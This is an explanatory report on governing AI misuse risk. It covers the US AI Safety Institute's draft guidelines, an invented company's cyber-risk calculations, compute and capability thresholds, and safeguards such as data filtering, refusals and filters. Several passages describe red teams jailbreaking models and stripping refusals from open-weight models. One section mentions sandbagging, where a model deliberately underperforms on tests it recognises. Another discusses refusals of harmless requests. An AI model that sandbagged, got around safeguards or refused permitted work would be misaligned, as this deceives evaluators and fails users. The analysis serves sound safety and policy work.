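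Testers should try to get the best possible performance out of the model by improving their instructions, giving it software tools or training it further. Attackers will do the same, often with more time, and the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. Testers also need to keep the test material out of the training data, or the model may repeat answers it was trained on.

When a red team attempts a harmless substitute for a real attack, the institute asks that the substitute be no harder than the attack. If a capable team fails at such a substitute, the developer has some reason to believe that attackers would fail at the real attack, but failure at a harder task would be very weak evidence of this.

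Objective 5 is to use these results to decide whether and how to release the model. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, checks that they work, and estimates the residual risk of the planned release. The same model may be fairly safe when only 50 known customers can use it and much less safe as a public download. If the risk is still too high, the developer can improve the safeguards, test for longer, restrict access or delay the release. The institute also advises a margin of safety, because attackers keep finding ways around safeguards after release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

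Appendix B lists mitigations that developers can choose from. Some change the model's training, for instance by leaving out biological data that might give it dangerous abilities. Others detect and block misuse, limit access or release the model in stages. Developers can also help strengthen defences outside the company, for example by helping makers of custom DNA screen their customers. If nothing else is enough, they may have to delay developing the model. The institute does not rank these options, and warns that their effectiveness varies widely.

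The institute never advises against publishing weights as such, and NIST stressed that it continued to support both open and closed models. The institute suggests that a developer first offer a model through its own servers, learn how people use it, and only then consider making the weights public. A few mitigations can still work after the weights are public, such as filtering the training data or using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. The developer can also work with the websites that host models to deal with versions altered for misuse. If it can no longer restrict access, it should at least use what it learns in decisions about later models.

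This approach is proportionate for weak models, but for a powerful one it leaves the developer with the least reliable mitigations. It also changes which tests are relevant. The institute advises red teams to consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to access to the parameters. Every attacker has access to the parameters of an open-weight model, so developers learn little about the risk by testing a version with filters around it.

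### After release

Objective 6 begins with monitoring the developer's own service and other places where people can get the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests scanning automatically first and having people check only the suspicious cases, which saves money and means staff read fewer private conversations. It also suggests that the developer decide who responds to an incident, plan for new kinds of misuse and, if the risk is high enough, rehearse its response.

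Under the draft, the developer should give employees and the public a way to report problems, and pay researchers who find flaws. It should also publish a "safe harbour" policy, promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they look for flaws in good faith and report them properly. Without it, a researcher who gets past a safeguard has a good reason to keep quiet, because they may have broken the terms of service.

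Under Objective 7, the developer publishes regular reports on its tests, its safeguards, the relevant training data and how it makes release decisions. It can leave out details that would endanger the public or make the safeguards useless. The institute also asks developers to share threat profiles with other companies and to send verified cases of misuse to incident databases. A company that learns how a gang got past its filter can warn competitors whose filters may have the same weakness. Outsiders can easily check whether a public report exists, but they have to rely on the company's own account of how well its monitoring works.

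### What the appendices add

Appendix C helps developers decide what a test result means. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts tests by setting, grading method, whether the model works alone or assists a person, and how closely the task resembles real misuse. The last of these matters most for interpreting results. The closest test is an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system, which is direct evidence of what an attacker could do. A safe substitute is the next closest, such as making a harmless virus with properties like those of a dangerous one. Developers can also test a single step of an attack, and failure at an essential step is strong evidence that a model could not manage the whole attack. Further from real misuse are a different task that needs similar skills and something much easier than the real attack, such as a simple quiz, where success proves little.

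In the draft's appendix on chemical and biological weapons, the institute noted that the best models often matched human experts on easy tests, so these tests were already becoming less useful. Once a model passes all of them, the developer can no longer use them to rule out danger and has to run a more realistic and more expensive study.

In Appendix D, the institute also lists lack of motivation as an obstacle to making such a weapon, alongside lack of laboratory skill and materials. Many people would never attempt something that looks hopelessly difficult, so a chatbot that makes the project seem manageable could raise the risk even if its instructions were mediocre.

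The draft gives detailed advice on uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. A study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and enough time for them to fail and try again. The institute also recommends looking closely at the best performers. If 19 of 20 novices gain nothing from the model and one produces a working procedure, the average barely changes, but that one novice poses the risk.

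One example in this appendix is confusing. In it, laboratory studies have found that model A gives "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory work. The institute suggests that B's developer might then conclude that B's risk is manageable. If the institute meant "insufficient", the reasoning is good, because a model weaker than a harmless one is probably harmless. As written, B might still help someone make a virus, and the comparison shows only that B adds little risk while people can get A.

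Appendix D also comes closest to matching specific abilities with specific safeguards. The institute sorts seven groups of abilities by how their benefits compare with their harms. Many legitimate researchers need help with reviewing literature or planning experiments, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. For help with laboratory problems, the developer might also verify that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Almost nobody has a legitimate need for advice on spreading a dangerous agent or evading DNA suppliers' checks, so developers may severely restrict such advice.

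Sorting requests in this way is harder for cyberattacks, the subject of Appendix E, because a programmer and a criminal may paste in the same code and ask the same question about its flaws. The institute therefore advises developers not to rely on refusals and filters alone. They can also require accounts and look for suspicious patterns over time, or give a powerful model to defenders before everyone else. Testing is easier than in biology, though, because developers can let a model attack a realistic but isolated computer network without harming anyone.

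The appendix also contains the draft's only worked calculation of risk. It starts from the losses that a type of attack already causes. A model can increase these losses by letting attackers make more attempts, by making the attempts more successful, or by allowing more people to take part. Suppose it automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack needs. Each attack then takes 80% as long, and the attackers can fit in 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If losses rise in step, the marginal risk is 25% of the current losses. One can extend the method to all three effects:

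added loss = current loss × (change in attempts × change in success rate × change in number of attackers − 1)

The institute cautions that the real relationship is rarely this simple. The increase would be smaller if additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks attract new attackers. For rare disasters, the institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood instead.

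### One company, from plan to release

Suppose a company called Calder plans a model for programmers and suspects the model could also help with cyberattacks. The company and all the figures that follow are invented.

Before training its new model, Calder looks at its previous model and a rival's popular one. Both can find simple flaws in websites. Calder expects the new model to find flaws in ordinary business software and write code that exploits them, so it writes a threat profile for a moderately skilled ransomware gang. The gang has to choose a company, break in, spread through its network, lock its files and collect a ransom. Calder thinks the model would help mainly with breaking in and spreading.

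Its analysts estimate that such gangs already cause losses of $400 million a year. They guess that the model would save a gang 20% of its time and so add $100 million to those losses. The board then decides that adding more than $20 million a year would be unacceptable. To allow for mistakes, it sets a working limit of $10 million.

The model will be dangerous without its safeguards, so Calder also has to protect the weights. It hires security testers, who find that a single engineer could copy the weights. Calder postpones training until access requires two people and the network blocks large transfers.

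After training the model, Calder tests it on a set of hacking puzzles. The model does better than both older ones, so the puzzles cannot rule out a serious risk. Calder then pays for a larger study in which people with roughly the gang's skills attack simulated company networks. Half of them use the new model and half use existing tools, including the older models. Those with the new model need 40 hours per attack instead of 50, and succeed in 48 of 100 attempts instead of 40. They can therefore make 1.25 times as many attacks in the same time, with 1.2 times the success rate, so losses would be 1.5 times as high. The added loss is $200 million, twice the forecast. Eight extra successes could be luck in a sample of this size, but Calder counts them to be cautious.

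Calder trains the model to refuse openly malicious requests. This won't stop a gang member who pretends to be checking his own software, so Calder also blocks the model from writing attack code for anyone except security firms whose identity it has verified. Calder monitors all accounts for signs of an attack. A red team playing the gang still gets the forbidden help in 30 of 200 attempts. If the added loss falls in proportion, 15% of it remains, or $30 million, which is above the ceiling.

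The board therefore postpones the general release. For three months, only the verified security firms can use the model, and they look for and repair flaws while Calder improves its filters. A new red team succeeds in 8 of 200 attempts, or 4%. This lowers the residual risk to $8 million, below the working limit, and Calder opens the model to the public through its own servers. It keeps the weights private because the added loss would return to $200 million without the safeguards.

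| Stage | Basis of the estimate | Added loss per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Comparison with older models | $100 million | Plan safeguards and secure the weights |
| After training, no safeguards | Study with simulated networks | $200 million | No release in this form |
| First set of safeguards | Red team succeeds in 15% of attempts | $30 million | Verified security firms only |
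| Improved safeguards | Red team succeeds in 4% of attempts | $8 million | Public release, weights kept private |

After the release, Calder watches for misuse, rehearses its response to a ransomware case and publishes a report that includes the $20 million ceiling.

The final figure is uncertain. If gangs actually cause losses of $1 billion a year, the same calculation gives $20 million, exactly the board's ceiling. The assumption that losses fall in proportion to the red team's success is also optimistic, because a gang needs only one working method, which it can use hundreds of times. The security firms' head start will help only where people install the repairs, and the institute notes that many organisations are slow to do so and that some old systems can no longer receive them. Calder would also need separate profiles for beginners and for state hackers. The exercise is still worthwhile,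 because critics who see the records can identify the assumption they reject and recalculate the result.

### How much risk is too much

The draft is most useful on procedure. A company's safety team could start following many of its recommendations within weeks and check afterwards whether it had followed them. These include testing at several stages, equipping the red team properly, securing the weights before training and promising not to sue researchers.

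The advice is much vaguer on the decision to release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to manage the risk "adequately" and choose "proportionate" safeguards. To document the final decision, the company records why it thought the risk was within its own tolerance. If Calder's board had set a ceiling of $250 million, it could have judged the model acceptable with no safeguards and kept equally complete records. Calder would earn the revenue, while ransomware victims would bear most of the losses. A company in this position is likely to tolerate more risk than the people exposed to it would.

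NIST has good reasons not to set the level itself in a voluntary document. Its general AI risk framework likewise helps organisations to rank risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". How much harm a society should accept in return for a useful technology is a political question, and NIST is a measurement agency. The estimates are also too uncertain to support an official figure, as Calder's $8 million shows. A single figure would suit some models badly, and the SIIA had already complained that the first draft treated dual-use models as if they were all alike. Finally, companies might ignore a strict limit, because NIST cannot compel them to comply, and could use a lenient one as official cover for releasing risky models.

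These arguments are much weaker as reasons not to ask companies to state their own limits. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked each developer to identify an unacceptable level of risk, and to set and document a threshold for every threat profile. In the second draft, it only tells developers to consider risk in the context of "organizational risk tolerances". The change also weakens the margin of safety, which used to be the gap between the estimated risk and the company's tolerance. It is now an allowance for the difference between the estimate and the real-world risk. A company can add a generous allowance to its estimate and still have no stated limit to compare the total with.

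Dropping the request was a mistake. Stating a limit takes a company little effort and makes it harder for the company to change the limit after seeing test results. If several companies published their limits for the same threat, outsiders could compare them and ask why one accepts ten times as much risk as another. Where a number would be meaningless, as it often is for biological weapons, the institute could build on how it sorts abilities in Appendix D, because a developer can restrict advice on spreading a pathogen without first deciding how many deaths would be acceptable.

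## Deciding which AI systems need stronger safeguards

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse asked developers to choose safeguards in proportion to the risk, but did not specify which models are risky enough to need the strongest ones. Somebody has to decide which models these are, because a thorough test for dangerous abilities takes a team of specialists several weeks, and most AI systems will never need one.

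To keep safeguards in proportion to risk, a government or company sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and asks more of those that could do the most. The boundary between two groups is a threshold, and crossing it should have consequences, such as further tests, stricter protection of the weights or a delay. Every threshold leaves some harmless systems above it and some dangerous ones below. Moving it usually reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

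### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 19 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 operations.

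Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*, wording as of 27 July 2026). Providers of these models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can contest the presumption with evidence about what their model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

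California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer starts from a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and adds 8 × 10^25 of its own, the resulting model therefore crosses the threshold. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

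South Korea also sets its compute threshold at 10^26, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, but a system there qualifies with "at least" that amount, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met its criteria, as Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). While no model qualifies, companies don't have to spend anything to comply with the rule, but officials also get no practice in applying it.

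Legislators like compute because companies know the figure early. Training takes so much planning that a provider can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, according to the recitals of the AI Act, cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria. But it measures what went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticised the Korean threshold as blunt and argued for oversight based on performance.

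### Capability and estimated risk

A capability threshold is a task or test score that marks a model as dangerous. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model relies partly on such a threshold, and the NSA's secret benchmark is another example. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template with sample wording. The template suggests treating the risk of cyberattacks as unacceptable once a model can carry out attacks of a certain sophistication on its own, unless the safeguards are adequate.

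A model's capabilities are much more directly related to harm than compute is, but testers can only measure them once the model exists. Harm also depends on factors other than capability, such as who can use the model. A model that can design a toxin is less dangerous on an isolated computer in a government laboratory than on a public website.

Estimating the risk itself should fill that gap. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They may use a single label such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of percentages and euros. Labels are easier to agree on, partly because they hide disagreement. Two companies can both write "unlikely" when one means one in ten and the other means one in 10,000.

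Putting numbers on risk forces companies to be clearer, but it requires guessing how many attackers there are, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk.

### Circumstances of use

Governments can also sort models by who can use them and what they can access. When the European Commission decides whether to add a model to the systemic-risk class, it considers the model's market reach, among other criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The appendices to the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, list other factors for companies to consider,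 including access to tools and physical systems, the degree of human oversight, how the company releases the model, and how easily people can remove its safeguards.

A system's access to tools and its number of users are often easy to check, but they can change quickly. A company may give a chatbot access to email and a web browser a year after testing it without either. The number of users is a better guide to everyday harms than to catastrophes. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will probably harm a hundred times as many people if it has a hundred times as many users, whereas a single competent user may be enough for a biological attack.

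### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The Code's safety chapter combines all four measures. It applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, so compute usually determines which models it covers, and capability then largely determines what their developers must do.

Companies that sign the Code first identify the risks that their model poses. They must all consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each of these, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels based on what a model can do. It may also base the tiers on other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

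At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company describes in advance which safeguards that tier would call for, and estimates when it will have a model that reaches it. For cyberattacks, an invented set of tiers might look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find well-known flaws in simple programs | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Break into a small, poorly defended network unaided | Identity checks for users who want help with hacking |
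| 3 | Break into a well-defended company network unaided | Access only for approved security firms, and much stronger protection of the weights |

A company whose best model is in tier 2 still has to plan for tier 3. Without that requirement, it could define only the tiers it had already passed and would have no plan if the next model turned out to be much better at hacking.

The company also sets acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may still release a model that reaches a tier, because it can add safeguards and reassess the risk. It must allow a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understated its abilities, and people who get around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not proceed. It must restrict or withdraw the model, or improve the safeguards and repeat the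 assessment.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose how much risk they will accept under the EU Code, but they have to choose before deciding on release. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend in the American guidelines that companies likewise decide what level of risk is unacceptable before measuring it. The EU Code is clearly better than the second US draft on this point.

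The Code also lets a company skip some steps, including evaluation by outsiders, if a new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and gives no other cause for concern. This saves effort on less advanced models that add little danger. However, a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if nobody put it through the full assessment, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

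### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It also promised to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

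Under the Seoul commitments, companies could base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the context of use or other factors, as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed them. Signatories of the Code have less choice, because they must cover the four listed risks, define tiers by capability and include a safety margin. They must also send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office without redactions, whereas under the Seoul commitments a company can decide that some details are too sensitive to publish.

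The UK government said the frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five were dated between April and September 2025, and Google DeepMind's was already version 3.0. Companies need to revise these documents as tests improve, and the Seoul commitments allow this if they explain the changes publicly. But a company can also revise its framework to raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

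The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries had agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The EU Code and SB 53 set no such capability threshold and leave that decision to the developer.

### Three invented models

Suppose a government wants to find the models that could seriously help criminals break into company networks. It has to consider three.

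Mammoth took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer, a large company, removed most material about hacking and weapons from the training data and sells the system to 40,000 European businesses for translation and customer service. Mammoth breaks into none of the ten simulated networks in a standard test.

Ferret, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, took 8 × 10^24 operations to train. A small firm trained it mainly on code and sells it to 2,000 businesses. Ferret breaks into seven of the ten networks.

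Training Meadow took 3 × 10^25 operations, and anyone can download its weights. Once testers have removed its tendency to refuse requests, it breaks into four computer networks.

The government could treat a model as dangerous if it breaks into at least five networks. It could instead ask whether the model would add more than $10 million a year to the losses from cyberattacks. The government's analysts guess that ten of Ferret's customers are criminals who would each carry out two additional successful attacks a year, with each attack costing $1 million, for a total of $20 million a year. Meadow would help each criminal much less, with perhaps one additional success every five years, but the analysts expect 300 criminals to use it, for a total of $60 million a year. Mammoth would add almost nothing. Or the government could look only at circumstances and select every model that has at least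 10,000 business customers or downloadable weights.

| Rule | Mammoth (large, harmless) | Ferret (small, good at hacking) | Meadow (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| California: more than 10^26 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| South Korea: at least 10^26 and other conditions | Caught only if it meets the other conditions | Missed | Missed |
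| Breaks into at least five of ten networks | Not caught | Caught | Missed |
| Adds more than $10 million a year in losses | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| 10,000 business customers or downloadable weights | Caught | Missed | Caught |

Mammoth's developer could contest the European presumption by showing that the model's capabilities are limited. The Commission could also designate Ferret as a systemic-risk model if it found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, but it would first have to know about the model. Adding access to tools to the list of circumstances would cover both Ferret and nearly every coding assistant on the market.

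Only the estimate of losses sorts all three models correctly, but it depends on guesses. If 30 criminals use Meadow instead of 300, the estimate falls to $6 million and Meadow passes. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model also does well. It covers Ferret, and probably Meadow, because it includes models that someone could easily modify for dangerous tasks. But officials would have to test the models first and then decide what counts as a "serious risk".

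Meadow's test result may also go out of date. Suppose that six months after release, outsiders have given it better tools and some additional training, and it now breaks into six networks. Its developer can no longer withdraw it, and the outsiders may have no duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Meadow, that threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals.

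### Efficient models and old thresholds

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its December 2024 model, V3, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each token. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. A month later, the company released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question, and some models do much better when they have more of it.

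A threshold that is out of date also covers too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest it quickly, and explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability. That October the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, announced six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 a year after the warning.

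If the EU raised the figure to 10^26, it would spare many ordinary models, but it would still miss Ferret and would now miss Meadow too.

A better solution is to use compute only as a first filter. Suppose 500 models exceed a low threshold, an automated test costs $10,000 and a full assessment costs $1 million. Fully assessing every model would cost $500 million. If the automated tests clear all but 25, the cost falls to $30 million, including $5 million for the tests. Because the automated test costs so little, the government can set the threshold low enough to include Ferret, for instance at 10^24, without burdening small companies much.

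Current rules do this only in part. Signatories of the Code run light tests at "trigger points", which can depend on compute, time, stages of development or new tools, but only for models already in the systemic-risk class. South Korea also uses compute as a first step. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combines a compute threshold with additional risk-based criteria. However, the threshold of 10^26 is too high to cover an efficient model.

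Some dangerous models will fall below any compute threshold, so officials also need a way to add individual models. The European Commission can do this, including after an alert from its scientific panel. California's definition does not let officials do this. In SB 53, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but they left the problem to future legislation.

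### Tests that miss what a model can do

Filtering by compute and then testing works only if the tests are good, and one weakness of tests is that a capable model can fail them by chance. A model that can break into a quarter of all networks will still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of trials (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Mammoth's score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although a hundred failures would be very strong evidence against that level of ability.

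Repeating a test does not help if the testers set the model up badly. A model may also perform worse than it can because it has recognised the test, which researchers call sandbagging. This concern has grown as models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Under the Code, testers have to use the best available methods against both problems. They should get at least as much capability out of a model as the relevant attackers could, and give it the tools that users are likely to give it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies have to send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies. This gives them a reason to repeat tests that were too easy or are out of date.

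When test results are unclear, the developer should strengthen the safeguards, as several did in 2025 over the risk of biological weapons. Some harmless models will then refuse legitimate researchers. This is usually acceptable when guarding against the worst harms, because an attack is irreversible, while the developer can loosen safeguards after better tests.

Training compute can also help here, because a model's behavior during testing doesn't affect it. When a model as large as Mammoth does badly at hacking, its developer should be able to explain why, for example by pointing to data it removed from the training set. If the developer can't, the testers should suspect that the test understated the model's ability.

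### Disagreement about acceptable risk

Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". If one company put the yearly chance of such an incident at one in 1,000 and another put it at one in a million, they could disagree about whether the definition applies.

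The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argues that naming an unacceptable level of risk is useful because people disagree. It makes them decide how much they will accept and sets a definite point at which stronger precautions begin.

A company that chooses its own level may still choose a very lenient one. In Europe, it may now have to defend that choice, because the European Commission can restrict access to its models (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

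Governments could also agree on a list of abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended company network unaided, that call for stronger safeguards. An AI safety institute is well placed to propose the list because it can test whether models have each ability. Companies could set stricter thresholds, but they would have to justify any that were more lenient.

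## Choosing safeguards and showing that they work

When a model is risky enough to need stronger safeguards, its developer has to choose them and check that they work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed many options in an appendix to its draft, and the British institute has since done much of the public work on testing them.

Where a safeguard acts largely determines who can remove it, and therefore whether it survives when the weights are public.

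| Safeguard | What it stops | Cost to ordinary users | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model learning dangerous material | Weaker answers on related subjects if the filter removes too much | Still works, but retraining can undo it |
| Training the model to refuse | Plain requests for dangerous help | Refusals of harmless requests | Anyone can remove it cheaply |
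| Filters on input and output | Harmful exchanges that the model did not refuse | Delays, interrupted work and less privacy | Anyone can leave them out |
| Identity checks and access limits | Anonymous misuse and easy return after a ban | Paperwork, and exclusion of people who cannot prove a legitimate need | No effect |
| Protection of the weights | Theft, after which the thief could remove the other safeguards | Almost none | No longer useful |
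| Response after misuse | Repeated use of a known weakness | Mistaken suspensions | The developer cannot repair or recall copies |

### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards suppress an ability that the model still has. Developers can also filter the training data to try to keep the model from acquiring the ability at all. Several companies had mentioned doing this by 2025 but had not published exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

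O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea openly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. A program searched every document for words on a list and flagged those that contained more than a few, about 9% of the total. In the strictest version, the team removed all the flagged documents. In a milder one, they used a classifier (a small model trained to sort texts) to review the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

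The filtered models scored far lower than the others on the removed subjects, no better than chance on one type of question, but did as well on general knowledge. The team then tried to undo the safeguard by retraining the models on the missing kind of text. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred.

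Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one retraining run to restore the knowledge that filtering removed costs about $50 in computing power, provided the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it. Filtering also does nothing about information that reaches the model later, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company serving its own model can make use of this weakness. It can train the model without the dangerous material and let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database that contains that material. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood every attack.

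In the same month, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's score on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities. The reduction is worthwhile, but it leaves much of the harmful knowledge in place.

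Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers typically publish the models' weights. The team left viral proteins out of the training data and compared models of different sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore had a larger effect in larger models. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Restoring the largest model's performance cost at most about $80.

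An institute can reasonably recommend filtering for open-weight models, because it is cheap and few other safeguards still work after a model is published. Filtering limits what people can do with a downloaded model if they don't modify it. It does not justify publishing a dangerous model if the likely attackers include anyone with $80, the right data and some experience of training models.

### Refusals, filters and false alarms

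Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which usually makes the models refuse harmless ones too. OpenAI reported figures for both in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. On harmless biology requests, the earlier GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals 70% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the new model. On the most dangerous biology requests, the rate of safe responses fell from 96.1% to 94.3% between the same two models. A company that published only one of these figures could present the change as pure progress or pure decline, so a guideline should ask for both. Developers can sometimes improve both at once, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

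A refusal rate is also a poor guide to what happens when someone keeps trying. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

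This is one reason companies add filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model determines whether the answer is blocked. On deliberately difficult examples, the whole system flagged 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases.

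Layers like these work best if they fail on different requests. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.25% get through both, but if the same requests defeat both, 5% do. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Attackers will still look for requests that defeat both, so a developer has to test the layers together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

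Filters can inconvenience many people because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 of a million conversations a day are malicious, and a filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations a day, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Checking the flagged conversations a second time takes time and may expose private messages to staff. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

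### Access, security and response

Companies can reduce these drawbacks by giving some users more freedom. OpenAI runs programmes that give vetted users more help with sensitive work in security and biology, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Individuals can apply to the security programme, but the biology programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get this access. Someone can also steal or lend a verified account, so identity checks work best alongside monitoring.

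When the company detects signs of misuse through monitoring, it can apply stricter filters to an account, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models label each user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off the business's other users. This also makes the businesses' own monitoring more useful.

OpenAI protects its model weights in much the same way the US draft recommends. Ordinary users barely notice these measures, because the burden falls on the company and its staff.

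### Five steps from requirement to decision

In February 2025 the British institute proposed a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse, which it summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer takes five steps:

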